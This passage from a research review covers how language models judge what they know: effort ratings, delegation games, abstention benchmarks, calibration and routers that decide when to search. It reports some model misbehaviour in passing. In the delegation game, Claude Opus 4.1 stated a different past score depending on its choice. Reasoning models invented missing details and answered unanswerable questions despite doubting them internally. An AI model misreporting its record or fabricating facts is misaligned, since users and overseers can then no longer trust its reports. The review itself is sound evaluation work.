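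Larger models gave lower effort ratings to the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings reflect the model as well as the question. Moran and Whiting's pairwise test would be a stricter check. It takes two equally accurate models that give a question different effort ratings and tests whether the one with the higher rating does worse.

### What a model says about its method

A model could also state whether it will remember an answer or work it out. The best-known evidence on such statements concerns the sum 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates this sum by combining a rough estimate of the total with a memorised rule for the last digit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that when asked how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1.

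Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without that guidance. If so, a model that outputs "I'll calculate this" may only be repeating what people say about arithmetic.

This is one example from a small 2024 model, which was explaining an answer it had already given. A less detailed report might be more accurate, since someone who describes the wrong method of addition is still right that they added. Newer models may also do better. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites research in which GPT-5 could report how it weighed different factors in a decision about as well as people can, while GPT-4o could not.

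Reports can also become accurate without being trained directly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences about things like the price and noise of a washing machine. They also asked the model to state those preferences as numbers. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its statements hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

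To see what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues trained small add-ons for new characters on top of the early and late versions, then measured which parts of each add-on mattered for choosing and which for reporting. In the models with accurate reports, the similarity between the two patterns was 0.34, versus 0.08 in the others. An accurate report apparently draws on the same stored preferences as the choice it describes. Researchers could look for the same overlap between a model's answer and its statement about how it will find that answer.

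### The test nobody seems to have run

The direct test would be to ask a model in advance whether it will recall an answer or derive it, then compare its reply with its internal computation. No published study appears to have done this. The survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues describes three lines of research on introspection, none of which covers the choice between recall and reasoning. In these studies, models report on their own activations and beliefs, detect concepts that researchers have inserted, or judge their knowledge of language.

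Two experiments come close to testing whether models can tell in advance what a question requires. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes one in which researchers alter a model's computation and ask the model about the alteration before it has written anything. They don't ask it whether a question needs recall or reasoning.

The other experiment, which Singh and colleagues re-examined, gave models false statements that contradicted facts they had stored, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Given labelled examples, the models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly the stored fact or the false one would register in their activations. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the stored fact and 54% for the false one. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the two names (here "France" and "Rome") as they enter the model, and it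 scored 50% and 55%. The model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it used information about its own internal state, and any test of recall against reasoning would need the same control.

Researchers could use the two copies of a model trained on invented people, described earlier. They would ask each copy, before it answers, whether it will remember Ilse Tarnow's age at marriage or work it out. The correct reply differs between the copies, so neither could infer it from the question's wording or from a scale shared by all models. The copy that learned only her age would have to remember it, because it never saw the years needed for the subtraction.

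A model that failed this test might still have information about whether it will answer by recall or reasoning, but be unable to report it. Researchers can look for that information without self-reports by letting the model pass questions to someone else and seeing which ones it keeps.

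## Declining a question or passing it to someone else

A system that lets a model decline a question or pass it on needs a rule for how sure the model must be before it answers. Researchers call this selective prediction. They measure coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers itself, and the error rate among those answers. A stricter rule lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate if the forecasts of whether the model will be right are good.

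### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a wrong answer costs *W*, a human check costs *C*, and the check always produces the right answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering unchecked costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average. This is less than the cost of a check only when

*p* > 1 − *C*/*W*

With *C* = 2 and *W* = 20, the threshold is 0.9. At *p* = 0.95, an unchecked answer has an expected loss of 1, half that of a check. At *p* = 0.8, its expected loss is 4, twice that of a check. If the person checking gives a wrong final answer with probability *e*, the expected loss from a check rises to *C* + *eW*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *C*/*W* − *e*. An error rate of 5% lowers it from 0.9 to 0.85.

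The rule needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets right 49 of the 50 that are easy for it, 23 of the 25 middling ones and 10 of the 25 hard ones. The three forecasters below rank these questions in the same order, so each has an AUROC of 0.88.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for easy, middling and hard questions | Coverage | Wrong answers | Total cost |
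|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.98, 0.92, 0.40 | 75% | 3 | 110 |
| Overconfident | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 | 100% | 18 | 360 |
| Underconfident | 0.85, 0.75, 0.30 | 0% | 0 | 200 |

The system answers every question itself when it uses the overconfident forecaster and sends every question to a person when it uses the underconfident one, so neither forecaster improves on having no forecast. Some graded answers would be enough to fix both by adjusting the cutoffs. With a cutoff of 0.95 for the overconfident forecaster or 0.5 for the underconfident one, the system would make the same decisions as it does with the calibrated forecaster.

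Gemini 3 Flash has this problem. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked it, before it tried each of 100 problems, to rate its chances of solving it. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.818, which is very good for a forecast, but their calibration error was 0.465. With an error that large, a threshold of 0.9 doesn't correspond to a 90% chance of success. Cao and colleagues reduced the error to 0.149 by fitting a small classifier to these ratings and to others made after answering.

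### The Delegate Game

Christopher Ackerman designed a game that shows a model's confidence through its choices, without asking the model to state it. The model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a simulated teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many right answers as possible. The prompt begins with a record of which of 50 earlier questions the teammate got right, so the model can judge how good the teammate is. Ackerman had each model answer all the questions alone beforehand to establish which ones it could get right.

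*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, his interim report on the forum LessWrong, checked whether models were more accurate in the game than on the full set. Eight of 11 models were more accurate in the game on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, but only two were on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts. Models seemed to judge their reasoning better than their memory, whereas most people would expect to judge their own memory better.

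However, GPQA offers four options for each question, while SimpleQA asks for a short answer. The difference could come from either the type of question or the format. Ackerman created the two missing combinations by removing the options from GPQA and having Claude Opus 4 write plausible wrong options for SimpleQA.

| | With options | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions | 8 of 11 models gained | Models did much worse |
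| Factual questions | Several models that had failed now gained | 2 of 11 models gained |

Success depended mostly on whether the models saw answer options. If question type had caused the gap, the models should have kept doing well on the science questions in either format. This result fits an earlier instalment, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, which suggested that recognising an answer gives a model a much stronger signal than recalling one.

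Even that was partly a product of the measure. A model that passes on far too many questions, or far too few, gains little accuracy even if it has a fair idea of what it knows. A model also loses accuracy if it changes a right answer to a wrong one during the game. It loses more when the questions aren't multiple choice, because a guess among four options is right at least a quarter of the time and a guess at an obscure fact almost never is. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o kept too many questions, Claude 3 Haiku passed on too many, and DeepSeek's model changed too many right answers to wrong ones.

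So the interim report used the Matthews correlation, which compares each choice to answer or delegate with whether the model got that question right when working alone. It is 1 if the model keeps exactly the questions it can answer, and 0 if its choices are unrelated to whether it can answer. Changed answers no longer affect the result, and a tendency to delegate too much or too little affects it less. By this measure, most models showed some self-knowledge on all four sets of questions, and results looked much more alike across the sets.

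The highest correlation was 0.32. A model that can answer 50 of 100 questions would reach this by keeping 33 of those 50 and passing on 33 of the other 50. Flipping a coin would give 25 and 25. In this example, a correlation of 0.32 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, far below the 2.04 that Reder and Ritter's participants reached on a small set of practised problems.

Part of the 0.32 could come from cues such as a question's length. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, repeated the game with 17 models and controlled for length, topic, human difficulty ratings and similar cues. The highest correlation was then 0.3, and there was no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions. The choices correlated more strongly with the models' uncertainty, measured by how evenly a model had spread its probability over the options, and the best model reached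 nearly 0.5. Yax and colleagues' trained forecasts showed a similar pattern on medical questions. The correlation with correctness may be lower partly because a single right-or-wrong grade is a noisy measure of knowledge.

These choices may not come before the answer. In the main game, the model replies with either an answer or a symbol for delegating, so a half-formed answer could compete directly with the symbol. Ackerman also ran a version in which the model only chose whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again later if it had chosen to answer. The effect became smaller but mostly remained.

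Delegation is only useful if the team does better than its stronger member alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to achieve this, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than its stronger member. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its track record to suit its decision. It gave its earlier score as 22% in a reply where it delegated and 64% in one where it answered.

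A second language model might be a less useful teammate than a person, because models tend to find the same questions hard.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions can't be answered by any teammate a model might pass them to. If a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, the answer depends on the dog's weight, which only the owner can supply. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models on them. The 20 datasets cover missing details, unclear requests, false premises, matters of opinion, outdated information and things nobody knows. To make unanswerable problems in mathematics and science, they took questions from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU and kept only the final sentence or so, which asks the question.

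The researchers measured how often a model abstained when it should have. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing counted as abstaining. A small Llama model judged the replies, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

Model size made almost no difference to abstention, even between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training to reason made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on. When s1.1 could think for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on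 another.

The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also describes reasoning models that detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't decline it. A likely cause is that their training rewards correct final answers but not declining. The developers of the Tülu 3 models published a version from each stage of training, and abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

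The 24% may not apply to other models, because it comes from only two pairs of models and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The weakness seems fairly easy to reduce. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models without causing many needless refusals. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports gains from a change in training.

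Like the test that Seo and colleagues criticised, these tests provide little evidence about self-knowledge, because the right response is usually the same for every model. But they show that a router needs the option of asking the user, since neither searching nor longer reasoning can find out what the dog weighs.

### How readily models declined in October 2026

By October 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they declined factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is right answers minus wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, so a model does best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5. On a test scored by accuracy alone, a model does best by guessing rather than declining.

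Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 11% wrong and declined or partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. If we count partial answers as declined, Gemini answered about 63 of every 100 questions and got 7% of those wrong, while Claude answered about 90 and got 24% of those wrong.

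Whether Gemini or Claude is better depends on how much an error costs relative to a check. If a person handles every declined question, and a check costs *C* = 2 and an error *W* = 20 as before, 100 questions cost about 165 with Gemini and 460 with Claude. Checking every question would cost 200. If an error cost no more than a check, Claude would be cheaper.

A low rate of wrong answers doesn't show that a model declines the right questions. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, the lowest rate of any model, but a model that declined everything would score 0%. To measure how well a model chooses which questions to decline, a tester would have to make it answer those questions and count how many it gets right.

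### Rewarding a model for giving up

Developers can also build the threshold into training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and an amount *c* in between for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". An attempt with a chance *p* of success has an average reward of *p*, so it beats the fallback only if *p* is greater than *c*. This is the earlier rule with *c* = 1 − *C*/*W*.

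Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails with this reward. Early in training the model rarely succeeds, so it gets more reward by falling back than by trying. It therefore tries less often, learns less about the task, and soon succeeds too rarely to learn that trying can earn a higher reward. Arora and colleagues showed this with a maze where a small network could either find the goal or step onto a safe square that was easy to reach. With *c* = 0.4, two standard methods ended up choosing the safe square every time.

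Their own method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm preserves the incentive to try as success becomes rarer. If the chance of success drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the average reward from successes falls by only 0.09, but log P(success) falls by 2.3. The formula also softens the cutoff. When attempts at a problem succeed with probability *q* below *c*, the formula's value is highest if the model still tries a share (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.6, that is half the time, whereas under the strict rule the model would always give up.

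Arora and colleagues trained small Qwen models on mathematics at five values of *c*, with a sentence in each prompt indicating how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting (*c* = 0.8) cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But right answers started at no more than 20.9%, so at least a third of the answers the cautious model gave were wrong, whereas a model that attempted only problems it had more than a 0.8 chance of solving would be wrong less than a fifth of the time.

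The model gives up partway through its reasoning. In one example, it works on a counting problem, writes that it may need more advanced tools, and then answers "I don't know". This protects the user from a wrong answer, but it saves less computation than a forecast made before the reasoning would.

### Confidence that doesn't change the effort

A model with useful confidence ratings could spend more effort on problems where its confidence is low. Cao and colleagues tested whether nine models do this. Before solving a problem, each model was told to rate its chances from 0 to 1 without calculating anything. It then rated its answer afterwards. For most models, higher ratings went with higher accuracy. But no model consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low, and several open models reasoned for longer when it was high.

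The paper's title is a little too strong in saying that models know when they know but don't act on it. Thinking for longer doesn't help a model that has no chance of solving a problem, so the ideal effort doesn't simply rise as confidence falls. Anthropic's models also often reasoned less when their confidence was high, which is a sensible way to use that confidence.

Cao and colleagues then built a harness, a program around the model that uses the ratings to control how often it tries:

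1. The model rates its chances before solving the problem.
2. It solves the problem and rates its answer.
3. A small classifier, fitted to the same model's results on 100 other problems, uses both ratings to accept the answer or ask for another attempt.
4. On each new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, its ratings and its reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake.
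5. If there are several attempts, a separate call to the model picks one without seeing the ratings.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harness raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. It made 2.4 attempts per question on average and raised the cost from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and having a model choose an answer was less accurate (53.7%) and cost $1.42.

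It is unclear how much the rating before solving contributes. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full harness got 47% right and a version without that rating got 45%. Retrying at random, with the same average number of attempts, got 45.7%. The margin of error for the full harness was about 10 points either way, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The harness also didn't help with confident errors. On the questions where Claude rated its first answer most highly, it was right 67% of the time without the harness and 64% with it. With the harness, Claude got far fewer retries on these questions than on the ones it was less sure about.

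### What a human checker needs

The harness always returns an answer, but someone could adapt it to ask a person instead of trying again. The person's task depends on the type of question. To check a politician's birth year, they need a reliable source, such as an official biography. The model's explanation is little help, since a model can justify a wrong year as fluently as the right one. A model with access to a search engine may be able to find the source itself.

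A long derivation usually has no source to look up, so the reviewer has to follow the steps, and one error can invalidate the steps after it. The reviewer could use the model's stated reason for doubt, which Cao and colleagues pass to the next attempt, to decide where to start. Some results are easier to check than to derive, because the reviewer can substitute a solution back into its equation or run a program on test cases. Checking Marie Curie's age at her first Nobel Prize requires both looking up the dates and checking the subtraction.

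The threshold therefore depends on the type of question, because some answers cost more to check than others. Suppose an error costs 20, looking up a fact costs 1 and reviewing a derivation costs 8. The threshold is then 0.95 for the fact and 0.6 for the derivation. If the model forecasts a 0.8 chance of being correct on each, a person should check the fact and accept the derivation without review. If reviewers of derivations still get the answer wrong a tenth of the time, the threshold for the derivation falls to 0.5.

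None of these experiments sent questions to real people. Ackerman simulated the teammate, Cao and colleagues gave doubtful problems back to the same model, and the models that Arora and colleagues trained on mathematics declined to answer. A test with human checkers would need to record how long each check takes and how many errors the checkers miss. It should also compare checking the questions picked by the forecast with checking the same number at random, as Cao and colleagues did for retries. In the example with 100 questions, checking the 25 hard ones would remove 15 of the 18 errors, while checking 25 at random would remove four or five.

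## Deciding when to search for the answer

Searching a collection of documents takes far less time and effort than asking a person, so a system can do it much more often. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Doing this for every question takes time, and a misleading passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Adaptive retrieval means deciding for each question whether to search.

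### Factual questions and missing facts

Searching for every fact and reasoning through everything else leads to unnecessary searches, because the model can already recall some of the facts. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, of which 40 need reasoning and 60 ask for facts, and the model can recall 35 of the facts. A router that sorts every question correctly by type would search for all 60 facts, although only 25 of those searches are needed. To make only those 25, it would have to identify which facts the model can't recall.

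Real routers make mistakes, and it is much easier to recognise a factual question than to recognise that the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose the type router misses three factual questions, including one that the model can't answer, and sends two reasoning questions to search. The knowledge router, which uses a forecast with an AUROC of about 0.75, identifies 17 of the 25 questions that need a fact the model lacks and searches needlessly for 24 of the other 75. One could also combine the two by applying the forecast only to questions that the type router would send to search.

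| Router | Searches | Needless searches | Missing facts overlooked | Total cost if an error costs 2 | Total cost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type, no mistakes | 60 | 35 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Knowledge, no mistakes | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Type, with mistakes | 59 | 35 | 1 | 61 | 69 |
| Knowledge, with mistakes | 41 | 24 | 8 | 57 | 121 |
| Type, then knowledge, with mistakes | 27 | 11 | 9 | 45 | 117 |

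This comparison gives each search a penalty of 1 and assumes that a search always finds the missing fact and never does harm. If the penalty for an error is 2, the combination has the lowest total penalty of the three realistic routers. If it is 10, the type router has the lowest total, because it overlooks only one missing fact. The knowledge router could use a more cautious cutoff, but it would have to search about 83 times to overlook only one fact. Question type is a poor trigger because most of its searches are needless, but a mediocre forecast can be worse when errors carry a high penalty.

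### When a search makes things worse

A needless search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) measured how often five retrieved passages changed the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on TriviaQA. Without passages, the model got 54.1% of the questions right. When the passages came from a small pool of relevant ones supplied with each question, 33.7% of all answers changed from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. When they came from a much harder search through 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, 14.7% changed from wrong to right and 13.2% from right to wrong.

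So the Wikipedia search made nearly a quarter of the model's correct answers wrong. At that rate, the type router in the example would lose about eight correct answers by looking up facts the model could already recall, and the knowledge router would lose about three.

These two rates also limit what any router can gain. A perfect router searches only when that helps, so it beats never searching by the share of answers that search corrects, and always searching by the share that search makes wrong. Its lead over the better of those two policies is the smaller share, which is 3.7 points with the pools and 13.2 points with Wikipedia. A real router that used the model's confidence in a draft answer beat the best simple policy by 1.1 points with the pools and 5.1 points with Wikipedia, when both were limited to an average of two passages per question.

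Ideally, a router would predict how much a search will improve the answer, but this is hard to do from the question alone. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tried three standard formulas based on how rare and specific a question's words are. The correlations between the formulas' scores and the actual improvement ranged from −0.08 to 0.14. These formulas are crude, and a classifier trained on the question's text might do better.

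Dado and colleagues also trained two sets of extra weights for the answering model. One predicts the quality of the model's answer from the question alone, and the other from the question with the passages. Both predictions are made before the model writes anything, and the difference between them had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.61 with the actual improvement from the passages. But this method needs the passages, so the system has to search before it can decide whether to use them.

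### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Evidence it uses | Decides before a draft answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of question complexity | The question's text | Yes |
| Asking the model whether it needs a search | The question and the model's self-assessment | Yes |
| Uncertainty in a draft | Token probabilities, agreement between drafts or stated confidence | No |
| Prompt that sorts questions into fact-based and reasoning-based | The question's text, as a language model reads it | Yes |

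Adaptive-RAG (2024) is the best-known example of a complexity classifier. It uses a small language model to decide whether to answer a question directly, search once, or alternate between searching and reasoning.

Its training labels came from two sources, which Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Fast or Better?*, separate into two classifiers. The first classifier's labels depend on what the answering model knows. Su and colleagues run that model on every route and label the question with the route that gives a right answer with the least computation. The second classifier's labels depend only on the dataset that the question came from, so they act as a kind of question type. For example, a question from a single-fact dataset gets the label "search once". Su and colleagues average the weights of the two classifiers, and users choose how much each one counts, depending on whether they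 prefer less computation or more reliability.

Asking the model is simpler. In one prompt, *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) tells the model to reply "Yes" if it needs outside information to answer accurately and "No" otherwise. Internal Confidence, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", could also be used to trigger a search. However, models often judge their own knowledge badly.

A draft answer gives more evidence. The model first answers from memory, and the system searches if the draft looks doubtful. If the draft is "She was born in 1887", the model may be almost certain of every token except the last digits of the year. Averaging the entropy over all the tokens would understate that doubt, so some methods use only the highest entropy of any token. Others sample several drafts and measure how well they agree.

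Writing a draft takes time, though. On TriviaQA with the Wikipedia search, Dong and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-8B takes 107 milliseconds to write a draft and 132 milliseconds to search and answer from one passage. A router that always drafts first is therefore faster than always searching only if it skips more than 81% of the searches. With five passages, it has to skip more than 53%.

A prompt that sorts questions by type comes closest to the rule of searching for facts and reasoning through the rest. In *R²ADAPTER*, Guo, Su and colleagues (2026) tested such a prompt against their own router. The prompt decides which search to use, not whether to search. It sends fact-based questions to ordinary passage retrieval and reasoning-based ones to a slower search through a graph of how people, places and other things are related.

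On three sets of questions that require combining several facts, passage retrieval alone had an average F1 of 60.7, and HippoRAG 2, one of the graph methods, had 65.8. (F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 100.) Using the fact-or-reasoning prompt to choose between them gave 61.7, hardly better than always using passages. Sending questions with at least two named entities to the graph gave 61.8.

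Guo and colleagues trained a router that reached 65.7 while sending a similar average share of questions to the graph. Its only input is also the question. But it was trained on about 15,000 examples on which both searches had been run, labeled by which search had ranked the relevant documents higher. So a question's text contains information that can help to choose a search, but the distinction between facts and reasoning captures little of it.

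Mistakes by routers that decide in advance are also hard to notice. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a wrong decision produces a weaker answer with no sign of the cause. Someone has to run the search to find out whether it would have helped, so anyone who deploys such a router should answer a sample of questions both with and without a search.

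### Thirty-five methods on six datasets

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight adaptive retrieval systems with 27 standard ways to estimate uncertainty from a model's output or activations. Every method used Llama 3.1 8B, the same search engine and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD need one fact, while questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several.

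The researchers measured how often the model's answer contained the reference answer, and counted the calls to the model and to the search engine. To assess self-knowledge, they tested whether each method's score predicted if the model could answer without searching. They reported the AUROC of this prediction and how often each method wrongly predicted that the model could answer or that it couldn't.

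| Accuracy (model calls, searches per question) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% (1.0, 0) | 63.6% (1.0, 0) | 31.8% (1.0, 0) |
| Always search once | 49.6% (1.0, 1.0) | 61.0% (1.0, 1.0) | 37.4% (1.0, 1.0) |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6% (2.0, 0.98) | 62.8% (1.5, 0.54) | 45.4% (5.2, 2.64) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% (4.5, 2.24) | 66.6% (4.1, 2.06) | 45.6% (5.8, 2.92) |
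| Rowen, hybrid version | 49.4% (55.0, 7.27) | 65.6% (53.4, 6.93) | 44.4% (61.8, 7.85) |
| Highest token entropy in a draft | 50.6% (1.7, 0.73) | 65.0% (1.2, 0.22) | 37.6% (2.0, 0.95) |

DRAGIN searches when the model generates a token that is both uncertain and meaningful. Rowen decides by comparing answers across languages and models. On the two single-fact datasets in the table, using the entropy of one draft did about as well as either method, with far fewer model calls. With 500 questions, differences of a point or two mean little, but the difference between 1.2 and 53.4 model calls matters.

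Moskvoretskii and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that simple estimates also match the elaborate systems on questions that combine facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the entropy method was about 8 points behind Adaptive-RAG and DRAGIN. It searches at most once, while those systems can search again after finding the first fact. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and SQuAD, the five uncertainty methods that the researchers examined most closely searched for at least 90% of the questions, so they were hardly selective.

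The self-knowledge scores help to explain why the elaborate systems didn't do better on single facts:

| AUROC for whether the model can answer without searching | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Highest token entropy in a draft | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

DRAGIN had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, but its judgments of what the model knew were close to chance. Its accuracy probably came from searching twice per question and writing better search queries. The entropy method was much better at identifying when to search, and on TriviaQA it could gain accuracy by skipping searches, since always searching lowered accuracy. A draft answer shows directly whether the model clearly favours one answer, and when one fact is enough, the extra steps in an elaborate system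 add little to that.

Adaptive-RAG's classifier, which takes only the question as input, was no better than guessing on TriviaQA but scored highest of the four on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Alkiek and colleagues' question-only classifier showed a similar difference between medical questions and general reasoning tasks. SeaKR, which estimates uncertainty from activations, showed the opposite pattern, scoring below chance on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

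### Commercial models in July 2026

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested draft confidence on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, all newer than Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 questions from each of the same six datasets. Each model wrote a provisional answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. If the confidence was below a cutoff, the system fetched up to five passages and asked again. On validation questions, the best cutoff was 0.9 for Claude and 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. With a cutoff of 1.0, the system searched unless the model stated complete certainty.

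| Policy, averaged over three models | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search for the same number of questions, chosen at random | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Search when stated confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Perfect choice between never and always searching | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

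The confidence router used 20.4% fewer passages than always searching but 28.2% more tokens, because it always generated a provisional answer first. The token counts for the random and perfect policies leave out that step. Low confidence only weakly predicted which questions would benefit from a search (AUROC 0.628). Gemini's stated confidence was also far too high, averaging 0.875 when only 37.5% of its answers matched the reference exactly.

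Even the small lead over always searching may not come from choosing well when to search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.5's router searched for every question, just as the always-search baseline does, yet its F1 was 0.015 higher. That gap is almost as large as the average lead of 0.016, and the extra prompt or random variation between runs could explain it. The difference from always searching was statistically significant in only three of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and in one of those, always searching scored higher.

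The models also differed in how often they searched. GPT-5.5 searched for 98.5% of questions, Claude for 75.9% and Gemini for 62.8%. On TriviaQA, Gemini searched for only 19% of questions, and its F1 was 0.023 higher than when it searched for every question, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. A router can avoid few searches if its model is rarely completely confident, or if almost every question benefits from a search.

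### Searching for answers that don't exist

Some questions are unanswerable. A forecast of success should be low for "Who won the 2030 World Cup?", and a router that treats every low forecast as missing knowledge will search for an answer anyway. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied such needless searches in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions have an unknown answer, a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or missing context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

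A right response is a correct answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. The researchers measure the average cost of one right response, which they call tokens per correctness (TPC):

TPC = total cost / number of right responses

cost of one question = *g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*

Here *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,000 and searches twice, the total for the question is 200 + 250 + 1,000 = 1,450. If it answers half of such questions correctly, its TPC is 2,900. A high TPC doesn't show which searches were unnecessary. Xie and colleagues look for the point where more searching raises the total without raising accuracy.

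They found that point with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, by raising the maximum number of search rounds from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while the cost kept rising. It also got steadily worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

Across nine models, allowing searches raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate at which the models correctly abstained from 54.7% to 47.7%. Average TPC doubled from 382 to 765.

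Documents usually record what people know and seldom mention that a question has no answer. For the unanswerable questions, only 13 to 22% of the retrieved documents suggested that there was no answer. When all the documents for a question suggested this, models abstained 89 to 99% of the time, compared with 16 to 20% when all the documents seemed to support an answer. Some questions may be more obviously unanswerable, both to the people who write documents and to the models, which could explain part of this difference. When Xie and colleagues added documents explaining that the questions couldn't be answered, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine ranked those documents too low.

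Xie and colleagues conclude that over-searching is worst in reasoning models and deep research systems, which search and reason at length to write a detailed answer. They suspect that reinforcement learning contributes because it rewards only the final result, which encourages long reasoning. The deep research version of o4-mini had a TPC of 38,900, 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without a search engine. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its TPC, from 517 to 1,492, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point and abstention fell by 1.2 points.

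Deep research clearly has a far higher TPC, but the comparisons of ordinary reasoning models don't show that thinking in itself makes a model search more, because TPC also counts thinking tokens. Without any searches, o4-mini had a TPC of 722, against 176 for GPT-4o-mini. Allowing searches raised o4-mini's TPC by 298 and GPT-4o-mini's by 652. The thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-235B showed the same pattern. With searches allowed, o4-mini also abstained correctly slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini (49.2% against 47.6%).

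Giving six models examples of when to abstain raised their average abstention from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points. Prompting the models to first assess whether the question could be answered raised abstention to 61.5%. A router could make that check before it predicts whether the model can answer without searching.

### Training a model to decide

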